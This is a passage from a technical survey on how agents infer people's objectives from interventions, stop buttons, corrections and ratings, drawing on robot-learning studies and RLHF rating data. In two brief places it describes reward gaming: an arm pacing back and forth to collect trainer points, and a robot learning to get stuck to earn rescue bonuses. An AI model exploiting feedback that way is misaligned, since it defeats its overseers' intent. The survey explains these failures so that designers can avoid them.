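A person who doesn't intervene may approve of the behaviour, may not be watching, or may dislike it too little to bother. Suppose the arm carries the cup over the laptop, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the owner minding. An attentive owner presses stop with probability 0.9 if they mind, and 0.05, for some unrelated reason, if they don't. A distracted owner looks up on only one pass in ten, so the probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.005.

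| | Attentive owner | Distracted owner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence if the owner minds | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Probability of silence if the owner doesn't mind | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Agent's belief that the owner minds, after silence | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Agent's belief that the owner minds, after a stop | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If an attentive owner doesn't press the stop button, they almost certainly don't object to what the agent is doing, but a distracted owner may simply not have noticed. A stop is equally strong evidence from both owners, because a distracted owner has to look up before pressing the button.

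The agent learns more from repeated silence only if the owner's attention varies from pass to pass. If the distracted owner looks up independently on each pass, about 25 silent passes give the agent as much evidence as one silent pass with an attentive owner. But if there is a 90% chance that the owner has left the room for the whole session, the agent's belief that the owner minds never falls below 0.47, however many times it crosses the laptop.

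The agent may not know which kind of owner it has. If it considers both kinds equally likely, its probability that the owner minds falls to 0.34 after one silent pass. Its probability that the owner is distracted also rises from 0.5 to 0.64, so the silence is partly evidence about the owner's attention rather than about the laptop.

When stopping the arm takes effort, the owner's silence can be uninformative even if they are watching. In the cup example, stopping the high, straight path gains the owner 3 units of reward. With this gain, MILE's function F gives a 0.98 probability that the owner stops the arm when c = 1, but only 0.02 when c = 5. In the second case, owners with a moderate complaint stay silent almost as often as owners with none.

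None of the three takeover models fully accounts for the reasons a person might let the agent continue without approving of its behaviour. Spencer and colleagues count silence as approval except just before a takeover, and RLIF gives the same reward of 0 to behaviour the person liked and behaviour they never saw. MILE allows for the effort of taking over, but has no term for whether the person is paying attention.

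### The choice of feedback as evidence

If the owner can either stop the arm or push it, the choice between the two is also evidence. Suppose the only available push would lower the cup onto the low, straight path. Both paths cross the laptop, so the agent learns nothing about the laptop weight from this push alone. But the owner could have pressed stop instead, so if the agent knows that the height weight is −1, the push implies that the laptop weight is at least −2.25. An owner with a lower laptop weight would have preferred to stop. A stop now implies a laptop weight of at most −2.25, compared with at most −1.25 when no push was available.

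Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback and then chooses an option within that type. For the first stage,

P(type i | w) ∝ exp(β₀ · expected reward from using type i)

The expected reward takes into account that the person may choose badly in the second stage. The parameter β₀ represents how reliably they pick the better type.

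Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people in a gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The person could correct the agent or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the best choice was to switch the agent off. An agent that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the agent could infer how much reaching the goal mattered from the person's decision not to switch it off. In new environments, an agent that learned from the choice between correcting and switching off had lower regret than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

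The extra inference is risky if people don't choose the type of feedback deliberately. When the simulated person picked the type at random and the agent assumed otherwise, the agent's beliefs were badly wrong and its regret was high. When the person chose at least moderately well, an inaccurate β₀ did little harm.

People may also choose a type of feedback because it is easy, and Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include effort. In the cup example, the owner prefers the push to the stop by only 1 unit of reward. If the effort of pushing outweighs that difference, the owner presses the button. An agent that ignores effort would then conclude that the laptop weight is at most −2.25 and rule out the true value of −2.

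## When people intervene and how good their corrections are

Two assumptions behind most models of corrections each hold only in part, according to recent studies that recorded how people supervise robots over many trials. The first is that people step in because the agent is about to do something they don't want, and the second is that they then move it to something better.

### A wrong objective or a lack of skill

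An agent can have the right objective and still behave badly because it lacks the skill to achieve it. Suppose the arm has learned the owner's weights exactly and plans to carry the cup low around the laptop, but a worn joint lets it drift onto the low, straight path over the laptop. The owner pushes it back towards the detour, but might have pushed the same way if the arm had meant to cross the laptop.

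If the agent compares the corrected path with the one it was actually following, it raises its laptop weight, which was already right. After enough of these pushes, it will make long detours that the owner doesn't want, and the joint will still be worn. To learn about the objective from a correction, the agent needs some idea of why the person stepped in.

### How competence changes people's corrections

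*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the task's goal. Each of 60 participants supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed paths the researchers had planned in advance. Without help, it would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the others. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, as if the robot had the wrong objective, and the rest missed the holes altogether, as if its aim were poor.

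| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Average time until a correction (efficient paths) | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Share of the path still to come at that point | 14% | 5% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, and sometimes needlessly. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. They suggest that a competent robot raises expectations, so people react to any sign of a mistake but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The timing differences may be less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because the analysis treated corrections by the same person as independent.

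We can also use the table to work out what share of corrections were unnecessary. With the competent robot, an average participant made about 4.7 unnecessary corrections and 15.6 necessary ones, so nearly a quarter of corrections interrupted a robot on its way to the right hole. With the incompetent robot, fewer than 1% did, mostly because it had far fewer successes to interrupt. A robot that learns from corrections faces the same imbalance, so as it improves, a larger share of the corrections it receives may have nothing to do with a wrong goal.

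By the same calculation, failures made up about 1% of the attempts in which people did not intervene with the competent robot, and 26% with the incompetent one. The paper reports these shares as 7.1% and 4.1%, and advises researchers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit its other error rates, which support being more careful when the robot is incompetent.

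Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones. A person who takes over needlessly still puts the shape in the right hole, but a robot that treats a lack of correction as approval may learn that a failure was correct. Unnecessary corrections are harmless only if the robot learns from where the shape ends up. If it compares its path with the person's, it would wrongly conclude that its own was flawed.

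### Inferring a goal from the timing of a correction

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether a robot could infer the right goal sooner by using the timing of interventions. Their data came from the same setup with 120 participants and included 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

Their WHEN model is a neural network that follows the robot's planned motion and estimates, for each moment, the probability that the person has stepped in by then. It receives seven features, including how directly the robot is heading for a possible goal, how steady its velocity is and how clearly its motion reveals where it is going. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

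P(goal | time of correction) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)

with both sides also depending on the planned path. The WHERE model ignores timing. From the place where the person grasps the gripper, and the speed and direction of their first movement, one network predicts where they will let go. A fitted distribution of how far from the goal people let go then turns this prediction into probabilities for the possible goals. The COMBINED model multiplies the two:

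P(goal | when, where) ∝ P(when | goal)^α × P(where | goal)^(1−α)

The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives timing most of the weight.

For example, suppose the robot is heading for the blue hole, and the person is six times as likely to intervene at this moment if the correct hole is red. The first movement of the person's hand favours red by only two to one. From the hand movement alone, the robot would give red a probability of 0.67. Including the timing raises this to 0.83.

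In the experiment, COMBINED inferred the goal better than either model alone when the researchers included only corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned path. When they added the remaining corrections, it did worse than WHERE. Near the end of the path, people often grasped the gripper close to the goal, so their hand position revealed most of what the robot needed.

The fixed weight may have contributed to this. The researchers chose it using corrections from the first 80% of the path. Suppose a late correction's position favours red by fifty to one and its timing is uninformative. WHERE gives red a probability of 0.98, but COMBINED gives only 0.69 because it shifts weight from the position to the timing.

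Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, since people usually let go very near the right hole. Timing therefore helps only at the start of early corrections, those made before the last tenth of the path. These were about a quarter of all corrections (876 of 3,585).

### What people react to

The researchers also compared the seven features with a single measure of optimality, like those in earlier models of corrections. It measures how much the robot's latest step lengthened its total route to the goal. The seven-feature model better predicted which motions people would correct. It also better predicted when they would correct them, except in the set with only the earliest corrections.

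The result counts against the idea that people intervene only when the robot's route becomes inefficient, although a model with seven inputs has an obvious advantage over a model with one, and path length is a narrow definition of optimality. Removing optimality as an input made the predictions worse, and so did removing the measure of how directly the robot was heading for the goal. Removing the distance to the goal improved them.

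This makes it harder to infer from an intervention whether the learned objective is wrong. Someone may step in because the robot's motion looks odd, even though it would have reached the right goal. If they dislike odd motion in itself, then smoothness is part of the intended objective, and the correction does show that the learned objective differs from it. If they only took the odd motion as a sign of failure, the correction is better evidence of how the motion looked to them than of what they want.

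### Comparing moments before the intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to extract preferences from before and after each intervention. They compared the corrected motion with the part of the plan it replaced. They also compared moments before the intervention with one another, under two hypotheses. The first is that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the person's view until they step in, so each moment is better than the next. The second is that it improves up to a peak and then gets worse. Since nobody observes the peak, the method alternates between estimating where it lies and learning values that fit that estimate.

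They then tested the learned values by using them to infer the goal and to forecast how many seconds remained until the person stepped in. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The forecasting errors are averages over several settings of the forecasting model.

| Source of the comparisons | Goal-inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
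| Steady decline, neighbouring moments | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Steady decline, all pairs of moments | 0.22 | 1.14 s |
| Peak and decline, neighbouring moments | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| Peak and decline, all pairs of moments | 0.50 | 1.20 s |

How people corrected the robot was most useful for inferring the goal, while forecasting interventions depended more on what happened beforehand. A model with a separate value function for each source of information did about as well on each task as a model using only the best source for that task. It also beat a baseline adapted from MILE on both tasks and worked nearly as well for people whose corrections it had not seen. Shuffling the past values made its forecasts worse, so how the values changed over time helped predict interventions, in addition to the values themselves.

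The steady decline fits the idea that people tolerate a growing problem until it passes some threshold, but it does not show that the problem is a wrong objective. The learned values depend on features such as directness and steadiness, which also get worse when a robot moves clumsily towards the right goal. Because the training data included the true goals, the network could also use any clue to them, such as the fact that a robot about to miss narrowly is already near the right hole. The forecasts were tested only on episodes in which a person did intervene, and the model knew the goal, so the test measured how well it predicted the timing of an intervention but not whether one would happen.

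### Stalled progress

In the *Q-OIL* study, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervise a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 transitions, or single steps from one state to the next. The robot learned by trial and error from a reward for completing the task, which was also what the participants wanted. They therefore intervened because the robot had not yet learned how to do the task, not because it was pursuing the wrong objective.

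The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how promising each state or action was. The robot's latest action was about equally good, relative to the best available one, whether or not the person was about to intervene. But the trend in the state's value did differ, and the value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before people took over.

Their progress-based model of when people intervene uses this difference:

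P(intervene) = 0.60 if V(now) − V(nine steps ago) < −0.158, and 0.38 otherwise

V is the value of a state. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61. To fall below the threshold, the robot would have to go from 50 steps from success to more than 80 within nine steps, perhaps by dropping the object. The fitted threshold therefore corresponds to a clear setback, although the paper describes the trigger as stalled progress.

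On held-out data, 17.5% of the interventions that the progress-based model predicted happened, compared with 11.4% for a model based on single bad actions and 8.4% for random guesses at the right frequency. More than four in five of the progress-based model's predictions were still false alarms.

The model did much better as a stand-in for people in comparisons of learning methods. In a separate study, four people supervised six methods on two tasks. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress-based model produced the same ranking of methods as these people did, and those that followed the other two models did not. The choice of simulated supervisor can therefore change which method looks best, which is a reason for caution about results based only on simulated interventions.

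### How good the corrections are

The participants' corrections were often no improvement. According to the reference policy, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish after each action. On average, it would need 3.16 times as many steps after an intervention action as after the best action, and 1.91 times as many after a demonstrated action. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

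These figures probably make the corrections look worse than they were. The reference policy measures speed, and some people solved the task another way, such as by grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Participants also had only two camera views and a controller that could not rotate the gripper. A correction may also need to start with a step backwards, which counts against its first actions even if it ends well.

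Even so, a learner that treats every correction as reliable can become far too confident. Suppose that, of two possible actions, six corrections favour one and four favour the other. If the agent assumes people choose the better action 90% of the time, it assigns a 99% probability to the majority being right. If people actually choose the better action only 60% of the time, that probability should be 69%. In the Boltzmann model, assuming 90% instead of 60% means setting β more than five times too high.

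Taking over from a robot is particularly hard when it has many joints. *ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, reports that even skilled operators hesitate, pull the robot's hands back or need time to adapt to its posture. On two tasks, a policy that imitated these interventions did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too. *ROVE* labels the adaptation period separately and learns which actions led to progress. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

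*When, Where, and What to Correct* compares copying corrections with learning from the task's reward, on three tasks where a robot's initial behavior was roughly right but imprecise. The table gives successes out of 12 attempts.

| Task | Original policy | Copying people's adjustments | Adjustments chosen by task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
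| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying people's adjustments made tray stacking worse, while a method that moved only in two or three directions suggested by people's corrections succeeded. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copying method could adjust all seven joints freely. But the successful method also relied on the corrections to learn when to adjust. Its detector, trained on the moments just before people stepped in, switched on in all ten test runs without a person present. A detector trained on moments during corrections never switched on, probably because the person had already changed the situation by then.

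### Corrections as guidance for exploration

Since corrections are noisy but somewhat better than chance, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them to suggest what the robot should try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward at every step the person controls. The robot therefore explores actions like the person's but keeps them only if they help complete the task. As the robot improves, people intervene less and the bonus has less influence.

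Reinforcement learning passes reward back to the states that led to it. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step and a person controls the robot for 20 steps. An ordinary learner would add about 0.46 to the value of the state just before the takeover, nearly half the reward of 1 for completing the task. The robot could then learn to get stuck so that someone would rescue it.

Q-OIL avoids this by learning two estimates of an action's value:

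task estimate = task reward + γ × task estimate of the next state

optimistic estimate = task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate of the next state

The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic estimate, but when it computes either estimate, it values future steps using only the task estimate. Each step under human control gets a bonus of 0.025, and the state before the takeover gets none. RLIF instead penalises the step before an intervention.

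With real people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than five other methods and needed fewer interventions. On three tasks with a real arm, its success rate was 10 to 50% higher and it needed about 30% less intervention, though only one person supervised the training. Methods that simply copied the simulated corrections did about as well when those corrections were perfect, but Q-OIL's advantage was largest when corrections were poor.

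Like the method that adjusted the robot's actions by task reward, Q-OIL needs a reward that already measures success, so it doesn't suit an agent that is still inferring one.

### Experience

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Each person watched four recorded missions and could intervene once in each by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next.

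Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, who waited until the robot was closer to actually failing because they knew it sometimes freed itself. Novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone, but help from the other two groups did. Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as the experienced group. In one mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. The study is small, and its analysis seems to have treated each person's four missions as independent, so the differences between groups are less certain than they appear.

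The robot's problems were all navigation failures, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or exploring the same place twice. An early correction from a novice was therefore little evidence of the robot's objective or its competence. The meaning of a lack of correction also depends on the supervisor, because an experienced one may have noticed the problem and decided to wait.

How often people intervene depends on the other ways they have of controlling the agent, as well as on how much they know. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. New users more often approved each action in advance, so they had less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work on its own and stepped in when necessary.

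### Reasons that people give

Unlike most of the robot studies, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked people why they had stepped in. Twenty people completed 400 tasks with an agent that used websites for them. They intervened for three kinds of reasons:

- The agent made a mistake or got stuck, for example by repeating the same invalid action.
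- The agent's actions did not match what the person wanted, such as shoes under $100.
- The website was too difficult for the agent, because of a complicated menu or a test meant to keep out automated programs.

Only a mismatch with what the person wanted points to a divergence in objectives, and even then the agent may have overlooked an instruction. But some of these interventions revealed preferences that the instructions had left out. For example, people asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was doing.

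People's actions after taking over can also help identify why they took over. One group of users in the study stepped in late and rarely gave control back. They were often just finishing the task themselves, so their actions were not necessarily corrections of the agent's behavior.

People interrupted Claude Code for similarly mixed reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the person had enough help to continue alone. Only 5% were to change the requirements, meaning the intended objective had changed. Anthropic used Claude to classify the interruptions. The largest category combines errors with missing information, so we can't tell how many interruptions involved a wrong objective.

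### Telling the two apart

An agent can get some evidence about why it was corrected by scoring the correction with its own learned objective. In the example with the worn joint, the agent gives the path it was following a reward of −20 and the corrected path −15. Its objective already ranks the owner's path higher, so the problem was probably one of skill. The agent with the wrong weights gives its high, straight path −4 and the owner's low detour −11, which suggests that its objective is wrong.

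Clumsy corrections make this test less reliable. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its objective is wrong. Suppose also that 80% of corrections score worse than the agent's own behaviour if the objective is wrong, and 40% do if it is right, which is within the range that the *Q-OIL* data suggest. One correction that scores worse then raises the probability of a wrong objective from 0.20 to only 0.33, and it takes three in a row to reach 0.67. With a skilled supervisor, whose corrections score worse only 10% of the time when the objective is right, one is enough to reach 0.67.

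This calculation treats each mistake as independent. If someone always grasps from the left, and the agent correctly estimates that grasping from the right is faster, all their corrections will score worse. The agent would become more and more certain that its objective is wrong, even if the person would be equally happy with either grasp.

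## What ratings, praise and punishment reveal

A person can score an agent's behaviour without handling the robot, so the person's clumsy movements don't distort the feedback. But the agent gets only a number, or a plus or minus, and has to work out what it refers to. Researchers have treated these scores as a reward to collect, as something to predict, and as a judgement of the agent's latest action relative to its usual behaviour.

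### A score as reward

The simplest approach is to use the person's scores as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its total reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) were among the first to test whether people's scores suit this purpose. They had untrained participants teach a simulated robot.

Such an agent can collect points without doing the task. Suppose the owner gives the arm a point for each step towards the far side of the table and ignores steps back. Crossing in ten steps earns 10 points, but going back and forth for 30 steps earns 15, and the arm can continue indefinitely. If the owner subtracted a point for each step back, the points would cancel, as they do in reward shaping. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that treating human feedback as reward often creates such loops,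 so trainers have to make sure their feedback can't be exploited.

### A score as a prediction target

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid the problem by not adding up future scores. They argue that an attentive trainer already considers the long-term effects of an action when scoring it, so the score directly labels the action as good or bad. Their framework, TAMER, learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. After each score h, the agent corrects its prediction:

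new prediction = old prediction + step size × (h − old prediction)

The agent learns nothing from a missing score, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Scores also arrive late, since people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. When actions follow each other quickly, TAMER spreads each score over the recent actions that the trainer could have meant. In one test, a simulated car acted every 0.15 seconds and TAMER assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so each score counted towards three or four actions.

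Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. A method that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in the first 500 games.

### A score relative to usual behaviour

TAMER is designed to learn one stable score for each action in each state. Knox and Stone suspected that no such score exists, because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, each participant's dog took a bad route (through the forbidden area), an acceptable one (a safe detour) or a good one (the shortest safe path). In the third round, every dog took the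 acceptable route, and participants scored the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Route in the first two rounds | Average score for the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

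where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. In the cup example, suppose the arm usually takes the high, straight path, worth −24 to the owner, and then tries the low, straight one, worth −20. The advantage is +4, so the owner presses plus. Once the arm has learned the low detour, worth −15, the same low, straight path has an advantage of −5 and earns a minus.

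The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the score. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if people's feedback equals the advantage.

MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praise makes TAMER unlearn an action. They gave a wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball. Suppose this raised the predicted reward for staying to 10, while the predicted reward for moving forward was 5. A single reward of 1 for staying then pulls the prediction for staying towards 1. With a step size of 0.6, it falls to 4.6, which is below the 5 for moving forward, so the robot drives off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. COACH learned all five behaviours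 they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used strategies that suited COACH.

The dog experiment only partly supports the advantage function. A dog that takes the acceptable route for the third time is behaving as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet the participants who saw this gave the lowest scores. Perhaps they expected the dog to have improved by then.

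### What a thumbs-down leaves open

TAMER and COACH learn which actions to take, but not a reward function that the agent could use on another table. To infer one, Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as a choice between the agent's trajectory and the one the human expected:

P(plus | w) = exp(β · R(observed)) / (exp(β · R(observed)) + exp(β · R(expected)))

A minus therefore means that the observed trajectory was worse than the expected one. The expected behaviour need not be the usual behaviour, so this also covers the participants who expected the dog to improve. But the agent never sees the expected trajectory, so a minus, unlike a correction, doesn't reveal the direction of the error.

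Suppose the arm takes the high, straight path and the owner presses minus. The owner may have expected any of the other three trajectories. If it was the low, straight path, the height weight is at most 0. If it was the high detour, the laptop weight is at most −0.75, and if it was the low detour, the two weights add up to at most −0.75. The agent can conclude only that at least one of these is true. This leaves an area of 24.75 out of 36 in the opening example's square of possible weights. A push down to the low path would leave 18, and a push sideways around the laptop would leave 13.5. The minus rules out the agent's current weights of +1 for height and 0 for the laptop, so the agent knows that its objective is wrong but not which weight to change.

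A minus can give the agent no information about the type of error. Suppose there are two equally likely owners, one who minds only the height (weight −1) and one who minds only the laptop (weight −1.75). Each expected a trajectory worth 4 units of reward more than the high, straight path. With β = 0.5, both press minus with probability 0.88, so after a minus the agent still assigns each owner a probability of 0.5. If the owner instead has to choose between pushing the cup down and pushing it sideways, a downward push raises the probability of the first owner to 0.89.

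People can also weigh several considerations differently when they score a robot. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 36 participants score a robot from 1 to 10 while it played the card game Set. The robot had to find three cards that were all alike or all different in each of four properties, and each board had one solution. A wrong answer could be partly right if it included some of the solution's cards or satisfied the rule for some of the properties. In regressions for each participant, nine gave significant weight only to the number of correct cards, seven only to the number of correct properties, and 20 to both, so a score of 5 meant different things from different people. All of these scoring strategies were reasonable, but in simulations some trained a learner significantly better than others.

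### How many bits a signal can carry

The information gain from a signal can't exceed the agent's uncertainty about which option the human will choose, and this uncertainty is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. The last column of the table applies these limits to the 1,371 candidate objectives in the simulation by Jeon and colleagues. Identifying one of them takes 10.4 bits if all are equally likely.

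| Signal | Options | Ceiling | Fewest signals needed to single out one of 1,371 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus | 2 | 1 bit | 11 |
| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.3 bits | 4 |
| Correction, with eight directions and eight distances | 64 | 6 bits | 2 |

A stop button has the same ceiling as a plus or minus.

A signal carries its maximum information only if every option is equally likely beforehand and the person's answer depends only on the objective. If the agent can predict a plus with 90% confidence, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits. Mistakes reduce the information too. If a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, a plus or minus carries at most 0.53 bits. At 50% it carries none, as *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) points out. In that paper's simulations, the agent still learned the task completely when the error rate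 was below 50%.

Noise can remove more information from signals with more options. If someone's rating is equally likely to be any number within two points of the one they mean, the information gained falls from 3.3 bits to about 1.2. If a push is equally likely to land on any of 16 neighbouring options, the information gained from a correction falls from 6 bits to 2. Some of the corrections in the *Q-OIL* study were hardly better than chance, so the study's corrections probably gave far less information than the maximum possible.

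Bits also differ in how useful they are. In the example with the two owners, the minus gave no information about which owner the agent had. The choice between the two pushes had the same ceiling of 1 bit, but its expected gain was 0.64 bits.

### What ratings can do that corrections can't

People can rate an agent's performance without being skilled at the task. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a helicopter, which most people can judge better than they can demonstrate. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version of TAMER for agents that learn from screen images, nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game. After 15 minutes, six of the agents played better than their trainers.

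Ratings are also easy to give. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate 100 simulated robot movements per task and to choose how many rating levels to use. They chose between 4 and 12 levels, and rated their workload 2.05 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

A rating can also cover a complete outcome, including features such as total time that nobody could correct with one push. It can express approval too, whereas the absence of a correction may only mean that nobody was watching.

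Finally, ratings can show how good or bad something is. A comparison between two poor trajectories shows which is better but, as Kharyal and colleagues point out, not that both are poor. Suppose the owner gives each of the four cup trajectories a score equal to its reward.

| Trajectory | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High, straight across | −24 | 1 |
| Low, straight across | −20 | 5 |
| High, around the laptop | −19 | 6 |
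| Low, around the laptop | −15 | 10 |

Lowering the cup by four units adds four points, so the height weight is −1. The high detour adds five points even though its extra length subtracts three, so taking four fewer steps above the laptop must add eight, and the laptop weight is −2. The scores determine both weights exactly, whereas the ordering of the trajectories alone leaves a region of possible weights with an area of 2.5 out of 36, including laptop weights anywhere from −3 to −0.75.

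The agent also has to know how much reward each point represents. If each point represented two units, the same scores would imply weights of −2 and −3.25. The agent could find out by asking for scores of two trajectories that differ only in length.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Biyik and colleagues, 2022) adds some of this information to comparisons by letting people show on a slider how strongly they prefer one trajectory. Kharyal and colleagues instead use only the order of the rating levels. This is safer, because people may not space their levels evenly, but it discards information about the size of the differences.

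### How consistent people's ratings are

In a study by Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, 90 online workers evaluated 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers this. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

| Definition of agreement | How often people agreed with themselves | Agreement expected from random answers |
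|---|---|---|
| Same choice of good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes people use all answers equally often. By this standard, scores within two points are at least as consistent as good-or-bad labels. But a two-point error can change what the agent does. If the owner gave the high detour 4 or 8 points instead of 6, the inferred laptop weight would be −1.5 or −2.5 instead of −2. With a weight of −1.5, the agent would carry the cup over the laptop on the second table, where the detour is longer.

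The good-or-bad labels were not very consistent either. If each person had a fixed opinion of each clip and sometimes pressed the wrong button by accident, 76.3% agreement would mean an error rate of about 14%. Each label would then carry at most 0.42 bits.

Part of the inconsistency arose because people's standards shifted. After correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores, and 15 of the 45 who gave labels, rated the second session significantly differently from the first. Yu and colleagues therefore developed a filter that sorts a person's scores into a high and a low group, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one of them. On a scale from −50 to 14, robots trained on the filtered scores earned an average of 4.2 points more than robots trained on labels. Robots trained on the raw scores did no better than the label-trained robots.

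A shift in standards can also look like progress by the agent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to select new AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the rating of one unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points, so the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for drift.

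People's standards may change even within a few minutes. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed scores that 50 people gave continuously while watching agents learn three video games. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen support this with plots and selected examples, which don't measure the size of the effect. They suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal.

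Their remedy is to compare scores only within windows of ten (about five seconds), which gives 45 comparisons per window, and to treat small differences as ties. For the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons outperformed agents trained to predict the scores directly. With all 50 people, the method did slightly worse in one game, unless the researchers combined many people's judgements.

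Another remedy is to remind people of their earlier standards. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) displays four trajectories the person has already scored and lets them revise those scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button, though very few people tried the interface.

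In the clip study, ratings varied more between people than within one person, and a typical scorer's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others. Asking a more specific question may reduce this disagreement. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), participants' scores for failed robot attempts had a standard deviation of 28.3, compared with 15.6 for their estimates of how much progress the robot had made. But progress estimates leave out how well the robot moved.

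### Ratings of language models

Developers train language models largely on ratings and comparisons, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to earn high predicted scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these judgements don't express a stable preference. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations, 20% of nearly identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

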